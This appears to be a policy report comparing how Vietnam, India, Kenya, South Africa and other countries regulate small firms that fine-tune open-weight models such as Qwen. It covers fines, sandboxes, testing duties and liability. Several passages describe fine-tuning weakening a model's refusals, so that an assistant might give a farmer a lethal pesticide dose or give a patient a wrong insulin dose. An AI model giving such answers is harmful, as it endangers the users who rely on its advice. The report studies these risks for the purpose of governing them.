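The law leaves it to the government to set fines. According to Dinh, the November 2025 draft had proposed fines of up to 2% of global revenue for repeat violations involving prohibited systems. That would have been a serious threat to a company like Alibaba but a small sum for a start-up. The authorities can also suspend a system if they find a dishonest declaration or when they handle a serious incident. Suspension is likely to worry a small firm more than a fine, since the assistant may be its only product.

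### Help for small firms and the testing sandbox

Under Article 25, small firms and start-ups are to receive help with the cost of conformity assessments, which check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. The start-up in Da Nang doesn't need an assessment, so it could benefit more from the free template dossiers, self-assessment tools and training, and from vouchers for computing, shared data, technical advice and testing platforms. The ministry is also to offer an electronic tool for classifying systems, and the tool's results would be advisory, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*.

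How useful this support is will depend on what the government builds. The law promises state investment in testing platforms and in language models for Vietnamese and minority languages. It doesn't mention safety tests in those languages, but a platform that included them would help a small health firm more than most of the other support on offer. Some of the money is to come from a national AI development fund, which the ministry plans to set up in 2026–2027, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.

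The start-up could also apply to join the regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing AI under supervision with some legal obligations relaxed. In October, Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) covered a press conference where Trần Anh Tú, deputy director of the ministry's Department of Digital Technology and Artificial Intelligence, explained the scheme. A certificate sets the trial's area, duration and scale, its safety and data protection requirements, and the circumstances in which the authorities can stop it. Participants get some protection from civil, criminal and administrative liability, but only while they keep to the approved conditions. Taking part doesn't give them the right to launch the product afterwards.

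Depending on the case, the application goes to a provincial People's Committee, the Ministry of Public Security or another ministry. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles trials involving sensitive personal data, according to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026). Such data very probably includes medical consultations. If so, a four-person health start-up would need that ministry's permission before it could begin a trial.

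A firm with a medium-risk assistant might reasonably decide not to join the sandbox, which can reduce a firm's duties under the law, because it has few duties to reduce. The better reasons to join are the liability protection and the risk assessment and safety testing available to participants under Article 25. For a firm with no safety staff, the assessment and testing may be the most direct help in the law, but the firm has to volunteer for the sandbox to get them.

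### Deadlines and oversight capacity

A new health assistant has to meet the law's requirements from the start. One that was running before 1 March 2026 has until 1 September 2027, because Article 35 gives older systems in healthcare, education and finance 18 months instead of the usual 12. The ministry can stop an older system before then if it finds a risk of serious harm.

The law was difficult to carry out at first. Firms with older systems had to submit a notice and a transition plan through the national portal by 30 June 2026, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. On 5 June, less than four weeks before the deadline, Tilleke & Gibbins wrote that the portal had not yet launched and that the government had announced no formal alternative.

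The Ministry of Science and Technology leads enforcement, with other ministries responsible for their own fields and provincial governments for their own areas. The law lets inspectors demand technical files, logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of an incident, but it sets no staffing level, budget or technical qualifications for them. An inspector could begin by testing the assistant in Vietnamese and reading its logs. To establish whether the start-up's fine-tuning had caused a bad answer, the ministry would also need somebody who could run the original Qwen model on the same questions.

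Outside testing bodies could supply some of that skill. Article 13 requires them to be independent and technically capable. In May, however, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to assess high-risk systems, let alone to test a medical chatbot for harmful answers.

It is too early to judge how firmly Vietnam enforces its strictest rules, because systems on the high-risk list generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. The authorities must publish inspection findings and penalties, so outsiders should eventually be able to track enforcement. Notifications and incident reports will probably provide earlier evidence, because the duties to file them already apply to new systems.

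How closely the health assistant is supervised depends largely on the risk class the start-up chooses for it. Article 10 provides for supervision of medium-risk systems through reports, random checks or independent assessments. The authorities look at low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint. A founder who honestly concludes that nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person, and so classes it as low-risk, may not hear from an inspector until a patient has been hurt.

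## India's voluntary guidelines

India has no AI law like Vietnam's, but for two weeks in 2024 its government asked companies to get permission before launching an untested model. The government now relies on existing laws and asks firms to manage AI risks voluntarily, as set out in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. An Indian start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model therefore has no specific duty to test it, though it may face a claim or prosecution after someone gets hurt.

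### The 2024 advisory and the start-up exemption

On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to label AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also needed the government's explicit approval to deploy such models in India, according to a briefing by the law firm JSA, *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). Days earlier, a journalist had asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it had given an unflattering answer. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to that answer and to the approaching national elections, so protecting patients or borrowers was probably not the main motive.

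Platforms had 15 days to comply with MeitY's advisory, and developers might have had to demonstrate or stress-test their products, according to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*. A stress test before launch could have caught weakened refusals, but MeitY had not published a test and might not have been able to require one. Advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*.

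Start-ups protested that the advisory would hold back Indian AI. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, wrote on X that only large platforms would need permission. He described the procedure as an insurance policy for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them. Start-ups therefore did not need permission, but consumers could still sue them.

On 15 March MeitY issued a new version. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) attributes the revision to ambiguities in the first version. The new version dropped the request for permission and kept the labels, which ended the special exemption for start-ups after 11 days. India's data protection act of 2023 also lets the government exempt start-ups from some duties, including the duty to keep personal data accurate when a firm uses it to make decisions about people.

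There is a reasonable case for exempting small firms from a permission rule. A large platform can pay lawyers and wait for a decision, but a company with four employees might run out of money first. A small firm's product may also be the only one available in its language, and it usually reaches fewer people, so a fault does less damage.

But fine-tuning weakens refusals in a small company's model as easily as in a large one's, and the small company is less likely to employ anyone who would notice. Under Chandrasekhar's version of the rule, Meta would have needed permission to offer Indians an under-tested Llama chatbot, but because Llama's weights are open, a start-up could have fine-tuned the same model, weakened its refusals and launched it without permission.

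The government could have let start-ups launch without waiting for approval and still asked them to run a basic test. It could also have based the exemption on what a product does, because a four-person firm can do serious harm with a few hundred users if its product advises pregnant women, but poses little danger if it sorts invoices.

### What the 2025 guidelines ask of firms

MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, had drafted them after the ministry received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier version. The committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage. One of the guidelines' seven principles is that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".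 The committee also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, which is nearly the opposite of the March 2024 advisory.

The committee wants firms to voluntarily adopt codes of practice, technical standards and audits. It expects some of these may become compulsory as the industry matures, and that risky uses in health or finance may need additional safeguards. But it left classifying uses by risk to a later framework.

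In December 2025 the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), stated that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Voluntary guidelines seem unable to forbid anything themselves, so any restriction would have to come from existing law or from sector regulators, which the statement makes responsible for enforcement.

The committee recommends a graded liability system, in which a company's responsibility depends on what it did, how much risk it anticipated and how much care it took. If courts and regulators treated testing after fine-tuning as part of due care, firms would have a reason to test even without a legal duty. However, the committee does not define due care, and a firm that never tests its model may anticipate less risk, and so bear less responsibility, than one that does.

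The committee also notes a proposal that financial regulators should tolerate first-time or one-off errors by AI systems. Such leniency would not suit a model whose refusals have been weakened, because the same weights would probably produce a similar answer for the next person who asked.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* do not mention open-weight models or fine-tuning. They list "customisation" as an activity in the AI supply chain, but the only roles they give as examples are developers, deployers and users, so a firm that customises someone else's model could be a developer, a deployer or both. The committee recognises the general problem of unclear roles and recommends amending the Information Technology Act of 2000 to define them and the liability each carries.

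### New bodies and help for small firms

Under the committee's plan, a small AI Governance Group of officials and regulators would coordinate policy, with advice from an expert panel. The government's existing AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards and offer safety tools, but it would have no power to punish firms. The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, designed to let firms report harm without fear of penalties.

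Small firms would get loans, ready-made toolkits, tax rebates on certified AI products, and cheap access to chips. By August 2025 the government was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates. But computing is a small part of the cost of a safety check, so a start-up that works in a regional language would probably benefit more from checked test requests and native speakers to read the model's answers. The committee recommends wider access to evaluation datasets, which could include such requests, but the example it gives concerns fairness.

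A tax rebate could do more for safety if certification required a test of the finished product in its users' language. The planned regulatory sandboxes come closer to this. They would give firms some legal immunity in exchange for publishing what they tested, which guardrails they used and what risks they saw, but firms could choose not to join.

### Binding rules on synthetic content

The government has since made some AI rules compulsory, mainly to deal with deepfakes. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended its rules for online intermediaries, the services that carry other people's content. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains that intermediaries must now label synthetic material, record its origin and act to detect unlawful content. The German broadcaster DW reported that they have three hours to remove content after an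 official order, down from 36. The duties also apply to intermediaries that offer tools for creating synthetic material, according to the industry body DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026).

These rules do very little about weakened refusals. They define synthetic content as audio or visual material that appears authentic, so they don't cover a chatbot's written advice. A spoken answer might count if it sounded like a real person, but the firm would then have to label the recording, not check whether the advice was dangerous.

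It is also unclear whether a chatbot company is an intermediary. In July the government told parliament that this depends on the nature of the service and what it does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). An intermediary that breaks the rules loses its legal immunity for what other people post. The drafting committee thought that many systems that generate content would not have this immunity anyway, so the penalty may have little effect on a chatbot company.

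### A farming assistant in Odia

A three-person company in Bhubaneswar might fine-tune Qwen3-8B to answer farmers' questions in Odia, the main language of the state of Odisha, and sell subscriptions over WhatsApp. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken this model's refusals, so the company's assistant could become more likely to tell a suicidal farmer how much pesticide would kill him. It might also give farmers the wrong instructions for diluting pesticide.

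The guidelines encourage the company to publish a report before launch on the risks its product poses in India, and they mention that the report could include adversarial testing results. They also suggest audits and a way for users to complain, preferably in several languages. The company could legally launch without doing any of this, as long as it obeyed the general law. Vietnam's law would at least require the company to classify the assistant and keep it safe.

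After an injury, several existing laws could apply.

| Law | How it could reach the company | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | Compensation for a deficient service; penalties for misleading claims about the assistant | Does not cover services provided free of charge |
| Negligence law and the criminal code | Compensation for carelessness; prosecution if carelessness causes a death | The family or prosecutor must show what a careful firm would have done |
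| Information Technology Act, 2000 | Offences such as online impersonation; probably no immunity for text the company's own model wrote | Has no rule on testing or on dangerous advice |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Use of farmers' messages for training without consent | Concerns their data, not the advice they receive |
| Rules for particular sectors | Central bank rules for lending; medical research council guidelines for health | The committee lists no AI guidance for farming |

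The Consumer Protection Act looks most useful to an injured subscriber. If the company offered the assistant free and earned its money from pesticide dealers, he would probably have to sue for negligence instead. He would need to show that a careful company would have tested the model in Odia after fine-tuning it. Because there is no official test or standard, his lawyer would have to cite published research and perhaps the voluntary guidelines.

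The data protection act may also take time to help. The government issued the act's rules in November 2025 but gave firms 18 months before most of the duties took effect.

How much supervision a start-up gets depends heavily on its market. If the same company used its model to assess loans, the central bank's digital lending rules would require transparency and consent. In healthcare, the medical research council's guidelines call for bias audits, an independent ethics review, and an agreement between the developer and the healthcare provider on who is responsible for what. Neither covers pesticide advice to farmers, where a wrong answer could be fatal.

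### Speed, and the lack of a duty to test

Supporters of India's approach point to its flexibility. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the government's quick retreat from the March 2024 advisory as evidence of nimbleness. A legislature would have taken much longer to repeal a bad statute. The main benefit for small firms is that they can launch a product without paying for lawyers or waiting for official approval. According to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), Ravindran argued at the guidelines' launch that India should not throttle AI adoption.

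The government has also added rules quickly in response to a danger, which is harder than withdrawing them. It published draft rules on synthetic content in October 2025 and had the final version ready less than four months later, without a new act of parliament. That supports the claim that India can move fast under existing law. It also suggests that the government could act on fine-tuned health or farming assistants sooner than a full AI law would allow, if it considered them as urgent as deepfakes.

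The main objection is that nobody has to test anything. The drafting committee acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and hopes that reputation, competitors and civil society will put pressure on firms. That pressure may work on a large company that journalists and researchers watch closely, but it is much weaker on a start-up in Bhubaneswar whose model's answers are in Odia and seen only by the person who asked.

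Critics also doubt that the state can do the testing. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared nearly a year after the guidelines described that institute as recently established. It warns that if India waits, other countries will define AI safety for the developing world. Odia speakers have particular reason to worry, because a foreign institute is unlikely to write a test in their language. The committee found that officials and regulators often lacked the technical knowledge to manage AI's risks, and a binding duty would face the same shortage of expertise.

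The government's position shifted during 2026. In April a new government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was planning to push for a single legal framework for companies that make language models and chatbots (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July MeitY's top official, S. Krishnan, said that the time had probably come to look at separate legislation (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). On 23 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warranted a law. Ten months earlier the government had told parliament that a general AI law was unnecessary at that stage (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

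Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper by early November. It had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models to explain the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). If the paper focuses mainly on those models, it may give little attention to the models that small firms adapt.

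The government may be able to influence some small firms sooner as a customer. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reported that the government would approve a list of start-ups and other companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments. It could require a safety test in the users' language to join the list, though this would not affect a company that sells only to farmers.

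Vaishnaw has also said that industry must take primary responsibility for AI's risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). For the assistant in Odia, "industry" could mean Alibaba, which trained the model to refuse some requests, or the three people in Bhubaneswar who may have weakened that training.

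## Kenya's stalled AI bill and South Africa's withdrawn policy

In 2026 Kenya's Senate considered an AI bill that included prison terms, but by early December a Senate committee had recommended dropping it. The clinic company in Nairobi therefore still has no AI law to comply with. South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy the same year and withdrew it after 16 days because some of the academic works it cited did not exist.

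### What the Kenyan bill would require

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The bill would create an independent AI Commissioner to assess risks, audit systems, investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems.

The bill, which the law firm Oraro has reproduced clause by clause with comments, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who puts a system into service or uses it under their own authority, other than for private purposes. The clinic would be both a provider and a deployer.

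The bill has four risk classes: unacceptable, which it bans, high, limited and minimal. High-risk systems are those in critical sectors, and the bill lists healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The clinic's assistant and a chatbot for farmers would therefore both be high-risk. Under Vietnam's AI law, a similar health assistant seems to fall outside the high-risk class. Kenya might also have excluded such assistants, because its minister would set the categories by regulation and could have narrowed them, as Vietnam's government did.

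Before launching a high-risk system, the clinic would have to assess the system's risks and its effects on human rights, and take steps to reduce those risks, including human oversight. It would have to make the system accurate, robust, secure, traceable and explainable. It would also have to keep records of input data, training datasets, outputs and performance for at least five years, and send the Commissioner a compliance report every year. For a system in any risk class, the clinic would have to tell users what the system is for, what its limitations are and how automated it is.

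The table lists the offences most relevant to a small firm.

| Offence | Maximum fine (Kenyan shillings) | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a high-risk system without the required risk assessment or mitigation | 5 million | Two years |
| Failing to assess the effects of a system on jobs | 5 million | Two years |
| Breaking the conditions of the testing sandbox | 5 million | Two years |
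| Failing to tell users about the system and its limitations | 1 million | Six months |
| Breaking the Commissioner's ethical guidelines, if this leads to bias, discrimination or harm | 1 million | Six months |

A court could impose both the fine and the prison term. Directors and officers would also be guilty if they knew of the offence and had not exercised due diligence. Five million shillings is roughly $39,000, more than Sentai Simons said JibuDocs had cost to build and maintain.

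*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026), a report on the technology site Techweez, also mentioned fines set as a percentage of turnover. The bill contains no such fine, but it lets the Commissioner impose administrative fines that later regulations would define, and those could have depended on turnover. Ngugi may also have confused the bill with Kenya's Data Protection Act, which caps penalties at 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

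### Whether the clinic would have had to test its assistant

For an assistant of this kind, the bill comes closer to requiring testing than anything now in force in Vietnam or India. The clinic could hardly assess the risks or keep records of the assistant's performance without asking it some questions.

But the bill does not mention refusals, fine-tuning or languages. A founder could list wrong doses as a risk, test the model with twenty questions in English and plausibly claim to have complied. The Commissioner could have dealt with this in the risk management guidelines called for in the bill, for instance by requiring a test in Swahili.

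It is also unclear when the clinic would have to repeat the assessment, because the duty applies "before deployment" and a firm might not consider a retrained model a new deployment. The annual report would eventually lead to another review, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in an afternoon, possibly months before the report is due.

Some duties would be hard to meet with any open-weight model. The clinic could keep its own appointment messages for five years, but it has no copy of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen. No one can fully explain why a language model gave a particular answer, either. Failing to explain an answer would not be a crime under the bill, because the relevant offence covers only risk assessments and mitigation, but the Commissioner could still issue an enforcement notice.

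The duty to keep outputs would be more useful. If the assistant harmed a patient, an inspector could read what it had told her. But a company with four employees would have to protect five years of people's questions about pregnancy, HIV and depression.

The bill has no separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and no rule for cases where one firm modifies another's model. Alibaba might count as a provider if putting Qwen on a public website amounts to placing it on the market in Kenya. Even then, the Commissioner's powers to enter premises, demand records and summon witnesses would be much easier to use against a clinic in Nairobi than against a company in Hangzhou, which is a practical reason to put duties on the local firm regardless of who is more to blame.

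The Commissioner would also run a sandbox, with priority for products that address national needs. A Swahili health assistant would be a good candidate. However, cautious founders might stay out, because breaking the sandbox's conditions would be a crime and the bill, unlike Vietnam's scheme, does not promise participants any protection from liability.

How well the bill worked would depend on the new Commissioner's office. Oraro warns that the office could overlap with Kenya's data protection commissioner and cybercrime agencies, and that it would need enough money and expertise for its many tasks. The bill requires the Commissioner to have a master's degree and ten years' experience in a relevant field, but leaves staff qualifications to later regulations. It also lets the Commissioner delegate powers to existing regulators. A medical regulator could therefore have overseen health assistants,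 which might have been quicker than training new inspectors to judge medical advice.

The bill also has drafting problems. Its penalties apply to offences "under section 34", but section 34 is about public bodies and the offences are in section 35. Another clause requires the "user" of a system to offer people human review of automated decisions, although the bill's definition of a user includes the patient. Oraro describes the ethical guidelines as non-binding, yet breaking them would be an offence if someone was harmed.

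### Why the Senate committee rejected it

The Senate's ICT committee was due to report by 2 May. In October Ngugi reported that the committee had rejected the bill because it found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. The committee expected the fines, the risk of prosecution and the ongoing paperwork to push local developers out of the market.

On 4 December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy. Kenya already has a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, so the committee evidently wants another policy document before it will support a law.

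Ngugi adds that Kenya's AI sector consists largely of start-ups with thin margins and little capital that adapt open-source tools for farming, healthcare, lending and education. The reporter does not attribute this argument to the committee, but it fits the bill's text, which has no exemption for small firms or for those that build on open-source models. India briefly gave start-ups an exemption in 2024.

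The objection about cost is stronger for some duties than for others. A basic check of a small model's refusals is fairly cheap. A human rights assessment, a yearly report and five years of records would probably cost the clinic far more, mostly in staff time or lawyers' fees. The penalties are also oddly matched to the risks. If the assistant took over the receptionist's work, failing to assess the effect on her job would carry the same maximum sentence as launching the assistant without assessing the danger to patients.

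The committee could have proposed a narrower bill that removed the prison terms, spared small firms most of the paperwork, and kept a short test for products that advise patients, farmers or borrowers. Its reported reasons concern the whole bill and do not show that such a test would be too much for a start-up. Oraro called even the penalties reasonable and proportionate.

Others in Kenya had pressed for more regulation. According to iAfrica, the High Court issued an order on 6 February in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened people's privacy and equality. In September the MP John Kiarie called for stronger protections, according to the headline of Capital FM's *Kiarie seeks tougher safeguards as AI takes root in Kenya* (2026). His call came in discussions that also covered whether existing laws were enough.

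The government was mostly worried about other risks. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a July speech by Raymond Omollo, the principal secretary for internal security, about cyberattacks on public institutions and AI-driven manipulation of opinion before the coming general election. A wrong dose in a private WhatsApp chat may reach only the patient, so it draws less attention than a faked video of a candidate, which reaches millions of people and the newspapers.

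### What the Data Protection Act does about a wrong dose

Without the bill, Kenya relies on older laws. Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) describes several connected statutes that deal with AI-related risks. For a firm that handles people's messages, the most important is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which governs what organisations do with personal data and has a commissioner to enforce it.

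Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a diabetic woman to double a missed dose of insulin, and she collapses. The Act gives people safeguards against automated decisions that significantly affect them, including the right to have a human step in and the right to contest the decision. These safeguards suit a borrower whose loan application a model has rejected, but not the diabetic woman, because the assistant gave her advice and she decided to follow it. Her lawyer could argue that telling a patient how much insulin to take is in effect a decision about her treatment. But even if a court agreed, she could contest the advice only after it had harmed her.

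She would have a better claim if the assistant had used wrong information about her, for example by confusing her with another patient, because the Act requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. But advice can be dangerous even when every fact about the patient is correct.

The Act also applies to the fine-tuning. The clinic needs a lawful basis for training a model on patients' messages, and health data gets extra protection. If the clinic had no lawful basis, the diabetic might make the unusual argument that the unlawful training weakened the model's refusals, so the breach caused her injury and the clinic owes her compensation. She would need an expert to run the original model on the same question and show that it would have refused or given safer advice. The argument would fail if the model's poor Swahili, rather than its weakened refusals, caused the injury.

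The Act's most useful requirement before launch is the data protection impact assessment, which an organisation must carry out when its use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A health assistant that reads intimate messages very probably needs one. These assessments usually cover leaks, consent and storage. The data protection commissioner could encourage firms to test for harmful answers too, but it is doubtful that the Act would let the commissioner require this for advice that has little to do with how the clinic handles data.

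Other Kenyan law covers the advice itself. Article 46 of the constitution gives consumers a right to services of reasonable quality and to compensation for injuries caused by defects. The patient could also sue for negligence or complain to a medical regulator. These routes may help her afterwards, if the clinic has money, but none of them specifies which tests the clinic should run before launch.

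### South Africa's draft and its invented references

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, published the draft policy in the Government Gazette on 10 April 2026 and invited comments until 10 June. The department called the draft a "work-in-progress" and a starting point, according to UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

The draft applied to all developers, deployers and users of AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *South Africa*. The law firm Bowmans noted in *South Africa* (2026) that the policy was not binding law, but advised businesses that develop, buy or use AI to start reviewing how they manage data, risk and contracts. Specific duties would have come later. Another law firm, Fasken (2026), expected a final policy by the end of the 2026/27 financial year, with strategies and supporting rules for each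 sector from 2027/28. Even on that schedule, a firm in Durban that fine-tuned Qwen to answer health questions in isiZulu would have had no new duty for at least a year.

For people harmed by such a firm, the most interesting idea was an "AI Insurance Superfund". The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* describes it as a state-backed safety net for victims of algorithmic bias and AI errors, modelled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund. It could have compensated a family when the firm could not afford to. Depending on its rules, it might also have paid victims who could not show which company in the supply chain caused the fault.

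The Road Accident Fund is not an encouraging model, since The Citizen calls it "embattled". A fund can also make firms less careful if somebody else pays for their mistakes. If firms had to contribute, charging less to those that tested their models in their users' languages would reduce this problem, but collecting contributions from thousands of small developers would take considerable work.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, before anyone had settled such details, in a statement on X that Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) reproduces. At least 10% of the academic sources it listed were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Made-up references are a well-known fault of AI writing tools, which explains the "hallucinatory irony" in Fasken's title.

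*We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) covers the fuller account Malatsi gave in September. By then the redraft was slipping to March 2027, the end of South Africa's financial year, so the new draft would appear at about the time the government had meant to finish the final policy.

The episode is some evidence of weak oversight capacity. Checking whether an assistant gives safe answers in isiZulu is much harder than checking whether a journal article exists, which takes a few minutes. A department that overlooked the easier check would need new staff or outside help to do the harder one. The department also made much the same mistake as a firm that launches a fine-tuned model because its answers read well.

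But this evidence is limited, because drafting policy is different from testing AI systems, and South Africa has universities and sector regulators that could do the technical work. Fake references also do not show that the proposals were bad. Outside scrutiny worked quickly, although a published bibliography is much easier to check than a private company's chatbot.

### Policies elsewhere in Africa

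The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 called on member states to adopt national AI policies. DLA Piper counts Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few that have done so. Policies and strategies usually set out what ministries should build or fund, and they do not bind firms as laws do.

A few countries have moved on to legislation. The IPU, the international organisation of parliaments, says the EU's AI Act has influenced legislation in countries including Morocco. It also describes an Algerian bill, still in preparation, that would set ethical and security standards for every stage of AI research, development and use. Rules on development could apply to fine-tuning as well as to the finished product.

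| Country or body | Main document | Status | Duty on a firm that fine-tunes a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 | Strategy | None; it addresses governments |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | Bill that a Senate committee wants to drop | None yet; the bill would require a risk assessment for high-risk systems |
| South Africa | Draft National AI Policy, 2026 | Withdrawn; redraft expected in March 2027 | None |
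| Nigeria | National AI Strategy | Strategy | None from the strategy; users of N-ATLaS must report its limitations under its licence |
| Rwanda | National AI Policy | Adopted policy | None from the policy |
| Ethiopia | National AI Policy, 2024 | Adopted policy | None from the policy |
| Morocco | Legislation influenced by the EU's AI Act | Legislation | Depends on the text; rules on the EU model would mainly affect high-risk uses |

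All six countries have data protection laws, which matter to any firm that trains a model on its customers' messages. These laws have much the same limitation as Kenya's when the harm comes from bad advice.

Nigeria's ministry doesn't need a law to place conditions on firms that use N-ATLaS, but it has no similar leverage over a firm that downloads Qwen.

### The dispute over European rules

Kenya's bill borrows heavily from the EU's 2024 AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026). One of the bill's aims was to align Kenya with global standards, including the EU's, as reported in The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. The debate was partly over whether a country with a young AI industry should copy a law written for a much richer market.

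There are good reasons to copy European rules. Lawyers and companies already know the definitions, and a start-up that hopes to sell to European customers would not have to learn two unrelated systems. A new regulator with few staff could also reuse European guidance. Oraro welcomed the bill's risk classes as an approach that experts recommend globally, because it aims regulation where it is needed. Without relying on the European example, Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that as AI influences hiring, lending and insurance, institutions must remain accountable for the results.

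Critics think the bill came too early. Mwanaspoti's *Why proposed law on AI is counterproductive* argues that it would add to digital regulation that is already too heavy, and warns against rushed regulation. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* accepts that human oversight is sensible for high-risk systems, but expects complicated compliance duties to hold back new firms. The Standard's opinion article *Kenya's AI Bill must encourage innovation, not suffocate it* recommends building first and tightening the rules as the industry matures. It suggests public agencies set an example by using AI responsibly, and cites India as a country that put digital capacity before strict regulation.

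India has since become a weaker example for this argument, because its IT minister concluded in October that AI's risks now warranted a law. Supporters of "build first" also tend to leave out that, until the rules are in place, the clinic can launch an assistant with weakened refusals, and its first patients bear the risk.

The critics are right about the burden, but some of the bill's strictest parts do not come from the EU's AI Act. The Act relies on administrative fines, with lower maximums for small firms, and prescribes no prison terms. It mostly lists particular high-risk uses, which do not include advice to farmers, whereas the Kenyan bill names whole sectors. The Act also places separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for open-source models. Nyamu's bill left those duties out, so nearly all of its obligations would fall on firms in Kenya. A closer copy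 of the Act would have burdened the clinic less in several respects.

Some of the text seems to come from existing Kenyan law. The clause on the AI Commissioner's budget refers at one point to "the Data Commissioner", presumably because somebody reused a passage from the Data Protection Act.

A better objection to copying the European law is that it depends on institutions Kenya would first have to build: standards bodies to turn general duties into technical requirements, accredited organisations to check some products, and national authorities with staff who can investigate. The EU can also put pressure on Alibaba because Alibaba wants European customers. Kenya has less bargaining power because its market is much smaller. If it adopted the duties without the institutions, it would have a law that nobody could enforce.

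European guidance would also leave out what the clinic most needs, which is examples of harmful requests in Swahili or Dholuo and of how its patients describe an overdose. Kenya would have to write that part itself, and it could start before the Senate passes any law. The Ministry of Health could publish a set of Swahili test requests and ask clinics to report their results, although it could not yet require them to.

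## Proposals for dividing the duty between model makers and local firms

Even if Kenya's health ministry published a Swahili safety test, nobody would have a duty to run it. Proposals differ mainly over whether that duty should fall on the company that trained the model or the firm that changed it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three options. Governments could regulate the firms that modify models, require model makers to guard against harmful modifications, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation.

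The three researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and wrote for the EU and the UK. Kenya has fewer inspectors than either and much less influence over a company in Hangzhou, so each option would be harder to make work there.

### Duties on the firm that modifies the model

A government could require firms that modify models to register, document their changes, test the modified model, replace any safeguards they have weakened, and report incidents. The main benefits, according to Williams and colleagues, are that the regulator could act directly against a firm that had made a model more dangerous, and that well-meaning firms would know what to do. A register alone would help, since nobody knows how many such firms exist.

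The compliance costs of safety duties weigh more on small companies, so some would probably close or never start, and others would ignore the rules if they thought an inspection unlikely. If every firm had to write a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its setting), there might be too few experts to write or check them.

Under this option, the regulator can at least reach the local firm when the model maker is abroad. The main constraint would be the number of inspectors. Suppose 300 firms register and a proper check takes an inspector a week. Three inspectors would need about two years to check them all, and by then many firms would have retrained their models. A small regulator could instead require each firm to submit its results on a short published test, and then recheck a few firms at random.

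Governments could also limit the duties to some firms, such as those with more than a certain number of employees. Williams and colleagues want the criterion to track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many firms. The number of employees is easy to measure but tracks risk badly. India's brief exemption for start-ups also tracked risk badly.

### Duties on the model maker

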